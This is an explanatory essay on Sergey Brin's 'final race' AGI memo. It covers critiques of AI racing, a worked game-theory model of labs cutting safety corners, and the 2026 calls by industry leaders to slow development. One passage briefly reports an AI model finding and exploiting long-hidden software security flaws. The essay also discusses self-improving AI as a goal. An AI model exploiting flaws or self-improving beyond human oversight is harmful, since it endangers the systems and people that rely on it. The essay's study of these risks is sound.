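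Axios's report on this conversation described two leaders who roughly agreed on a date for AGI, while VentureBeat described a "philosophical tension" between a founder who wanted to be first and a scientist who warned of overreach. Axios was closer on the dates, since one guess was just before 2030 and the other just after.

VentureBeat had a better case on what the two men meant by AGI. Hassabis wanted a system that could do what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie did with the same kind of brain. It also had to be consistent enough that a team of experts might need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in it, whereas one person could find a hole in the systems of the time within minutes. In an interview at AGI House in June 2026, Brin said he thinks of AGI as AI that "can actually improve itself", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond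 It*, though he allowed that people who expect it to do anything a person can do are probably "more correct". If he already thought so in 2025, he and Hassabis were predicting dates for different events. Hassabis has since moved a little towards Brin's date. In Axios's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible.

VentureBeat also published the closest thing to a direct response to Brin's declaration on safety grounds. Near the end of a mostly admiring article, it suggested that the declaration might push competitors to speed up, but it named none that had done so. No safety researcher seems to have responded to the declaration specifically.

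Brin said that Google intended to be first, which is weaker than saying that it must be. He did not explain in his memo or reported remarks why the world would be better off if Google won. The strongest criticism therefore comes from people writing about AGI races in general.

### The general case against racing

Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced his departure a month before Brin's memo. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no company had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He added that even a company that wants to be responsible faces competitors that cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up.

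In the same article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "a race towards the edge of a cliff". He pointed out that chief executives taking part had themselves put a significant probability on human extinction. Both men made these general arguments before Brin wrote his memo.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had examined the language of racing much earlier, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. Such talk, they argued, could make rivals more fearful and less willing to cooperate, and might help start a race that had not yet begun. They were thinking mainly of governments, but theirs is the general argument most relevant to Brin's statements because it concerns what people say.

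*Against racing to AGI*, a more recent draft by Leonard Dung and a co-author, goes further than Adler. Adler thinks speeding up may be sensible for each company even though it is bad for all of them. Dung and his co-author argue that it isn't sensible even for the racers, and that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. They focus mainly on powerful nations, and their argument about private benefits may be weaker for a company. Google could gain customers and investors by being first even if its home country gained little.

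### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models Adler's trap mathematically. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down, and the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

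More enmity between teams makes the outcome more dangerous, and having more teams generally does too. The danger falls when capability matters more than risk-taking, because a strong team can then be careful and still win. Less obviously, teams may take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns its rival is close behind also learns that a little less caution could decide the race.

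An invented example with only two levels of safety shows how this works. Two equal teams each win half the time, and a careful winner's AI is safe 90% of the time. If one team alone cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time, but its AI is then safe only 80% of the time. If both cut corners, each wins half the time at 80% safety. Let *b* be the value a team puts on a safe win by its rival, which is the same as 1 − *e*. Its average score is then:

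| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 0.45 + 0.45*b* | 0.18 + 0.64*b* |
| Team cuts corners | 0.64 + 0.18*b* | 0.40 + 0.40*b* |

Against a careful rival, a team does better by cutting corners if 0.64 + 0.18*b* is larger than 0.45 + 0.45*b*, which is true when *b* is below about 0.70. Against a rival that has already cut corners, the same comparison in the right-hand column gives a threshold of about 0.92. The chance of disaster is 10% if both teams are careful, 18% if one cuts corners and 20% if both do.

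If *b* is below 0.70, each team cuts corners whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the real race that way. If *b* is above 0.92, both teams stay careful.

Between the two thresholds, each team's choice depends on what it believes about the other. When *b* = 0.8, a team that trusts its rival to be careful scores 0.81 by being careful and 0.784 by cutting corners, so it has no reason to cut them. If it thinks there is more than about a 48% chance that its rival has cut corners, it does better by cutting them too. Two teams that would both prefer a careful race can therefore both cut corners because they suspect each other.

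Race framing can therefore do harm in two ways. It can lower *b* by persuading people that a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, or it can persuade them that the rival has already stopped being careful. Brin's use of the word "final" in the February memo does the first, because it implies that coming second is worth very little. He did less to suggest that rivals had become careless. He told researchers that competition had accelerated, but he did not accuse anyone of skipping safety tests, and a rival can move faster by buying more chips or writing better code.

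### The case for Brin's words

Google's competitors already believed they were in a race before Brin's memo. In the same week as Adler's post, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable model, and within days Sam Altman responded by promising to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, as Nolan reported. Politicians were also talking about AI as a race. Two weeks before Brin's memo, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line quoted in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

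This defence answers the charge that Brin started the race better than the charge that he made it worse. Even someone who describes a race accurately chooses how to describe it, and "final" was a prediction that events have not supported so far. According to Cai, Google lost the lead it had won with Gemini 3 when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that by December 2026 it was gaining ground with Gemini 4. Companies that lost the lead have won it back, which suggests that falling behind for a while matters less than "final" implies. A true takeoff might change that, and Brin presumably had this possibility in mind.

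His supporters could also say that a leading company has more influence over safety than one that trails, because it can set an example, customers copy its methods, and governments listen to it. Hassabis came close to this argument at I/O when Kantrowitz asked whether one company would dominate. He suggested that after the first AGI systems exist, developers could use them to produce many others with "safe architectures", which is a reason to want careful people to build the first system. Brin has not publicly made this argument, at least not in connection with the memo or the I/O statement.

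The problem with the argument from influence is that every company can make it. If each team in the invented example instead believes its rival's AI would be safe only 60% of the time, even a team that values a rival's safe win as highly as its own has reason to cut corners, because it calculates that doing so raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 75% to 76%. If both teams believe this and both are wrong, they both cut corners, and the real chance of safety falls from 90% to 80%. The argument therefore depends on how accurately a company judges its competitors, and people tend to judge competitors harshly.

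Brin told students at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had an advantage because of its years of research, custom chips and data centres, and that "very few have that scale", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team with such an advantage can be more cautious than the others. If Brin is right about the advantage, Google has less need than most to sacrifice safety for speed.

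### What would show that words changed conduct

Nobody has shown that Brin's phrases "the final race" or "the very first AGI" changed a decision about safety, at Google or elsewhere. Good evidence would include meeting records in which managers cited his words as a reason to shorten a test. If safety testing of Gemini shrank after February 2025 while testing at other companies did not, the memo would be a plausible cause, but that comparison is hard to make because the whole industry was speeding up. For the same reason, the late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot settle whether his words had an effect.

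Release dates are a poor substitute for this evidence. Google delayed its flagship model in 2026 because of weak results in areas such as coding, according to Cai, and not because of safety concerns.

A later memo is more clearly linked to what engineers did. Brin wrote that "to win the final sprint, we must urgently bridge the gap" in the ability of Google's models to carry out tasks as agents, according to TechRadar's *'We must urgently bridge the gap'*, which relayed a report by The Information in April 2026. He had written about the final race fourteen months earlier. Google formed a "strike team" to catch up with Anthropic's coding tools, and Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took part directly.

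The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that Brin this time required, rather than recommended, that every Gemini engineer use Google's internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks, and that he described better coding as a stepping stone to AI that can improve itself. The order shows that he could change how the team worked, but not that he changed how it tested for danger. A team that hands more of its work to agents does, however, have more of their work to check.

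### AGI as a marketing idea

Other critics object to the race for nearly the opposite reason, because they doubt that there is anything at the end of it. Wilkins used this argument against Brin in his Futurism article by quoting the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who saw no need for anyone to have the largest model and asked, "What kind of pissing contest is this?" Futurism also put the question directly under its headline about Brin, where a reader could easily take it for a reply, but Gebru had asked it on a podcast in 2023. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google's ethical AI team, from which, by Wilkins's account, she was fired over a paper on the risks of AI. She was criticizing everyone who was building AGI, and said they could make whatever they were building look like AGI because they were the loudest and had the most money.

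The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case at greater length in *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a jumble of different technologies, and that people who warn of an AI apocalypse help the sellers by exaggerating what the products can do. Their argument is also a general one, and they must have written it before Brin's I/O statement, which came the same month the book did.

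AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the related argument that treating AGI as destiny makes it the most urgent question for humanity, ahead of democratic government, environmental limits and holding companies to account. Its examples of problems that get pushed aside include the energy that companies use in the race.

These sceptics cannot be wholly right if Adler and Russell are, because a technology that never arrives cannot escape human control. Pursuing it can still waste money and electricity, however. Wilkins wrote in early 2025 that most evidence pointed to a slowdown in AI progress, but progress did not slow down. By the spring of 2026, an Anthropic model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's own code, according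 to Axios.

The sceptics are still partly right, because a company that chooses the definition of AGI can also choose when to announce that it has won. Under the definition Brin gave at AGI House, Gemini could become the first AGI by improving itself, even if it could not cope with the physical world, which he said the broader definition requires. The same system would fail Hassabis's standard. The claim to have built "the very first AGI" would be equally useful in advertising whichever definition Google used.

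### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, criticism of the race began to come from inside the leading companies. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Google, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, they wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Pachocki and the petitioners were not responding to Brin, but they rejected the attitude that Brin's critics had seen in the memo.

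Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for companies to slow down. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

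One of Amodei's proposals would give outside evaluators the same access to a company as its employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it. In the invented example, such evaluators would help most when *b* lies between 0.70 and 0.92, because they could assure each team that the other was being careful. Below 0.70, a team gains by cutting corners even if it trusts its rival, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. The evaluators would also need to report on safety without revealing how far ahead each company was, given what Armstrong and his colleagues found about knowledge of capabilities.

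Hassabis backed Amodei the next day, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He had already called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). His colleague Shane Legg had told Axios in April 2025 that AGI "can and should be regulated".

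By September, however, Hassabis was DeepMind's chair, and Kavukcuoglu, who Cai reports had Brin's backing, had the final say on its major decisions. Hassabis's support for a direction did not bind the people now running Gemini. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was still talking about the race in ordinary commercial terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, reports that in July Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was losing.

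Brin appears to have said nothing in public about the petition or Amodei's proposals. His most relevant remark came shortly before both, at AGI House in June, when someone asked him what would follow AGI. He had no answer, and said that "everybody is pretty focused on accelerating the growth in AI right now". It would be unfair to count this as opposition to a slowdown, since he was describing the industry and nobody had asked him about slowing down. But Search Engine Journal reports that he also told the audience he was "deep into" work on self-improvement, the part of AI development that most worries advocates of pacing. Brin was seeking more resources for this work inside Google that summer.
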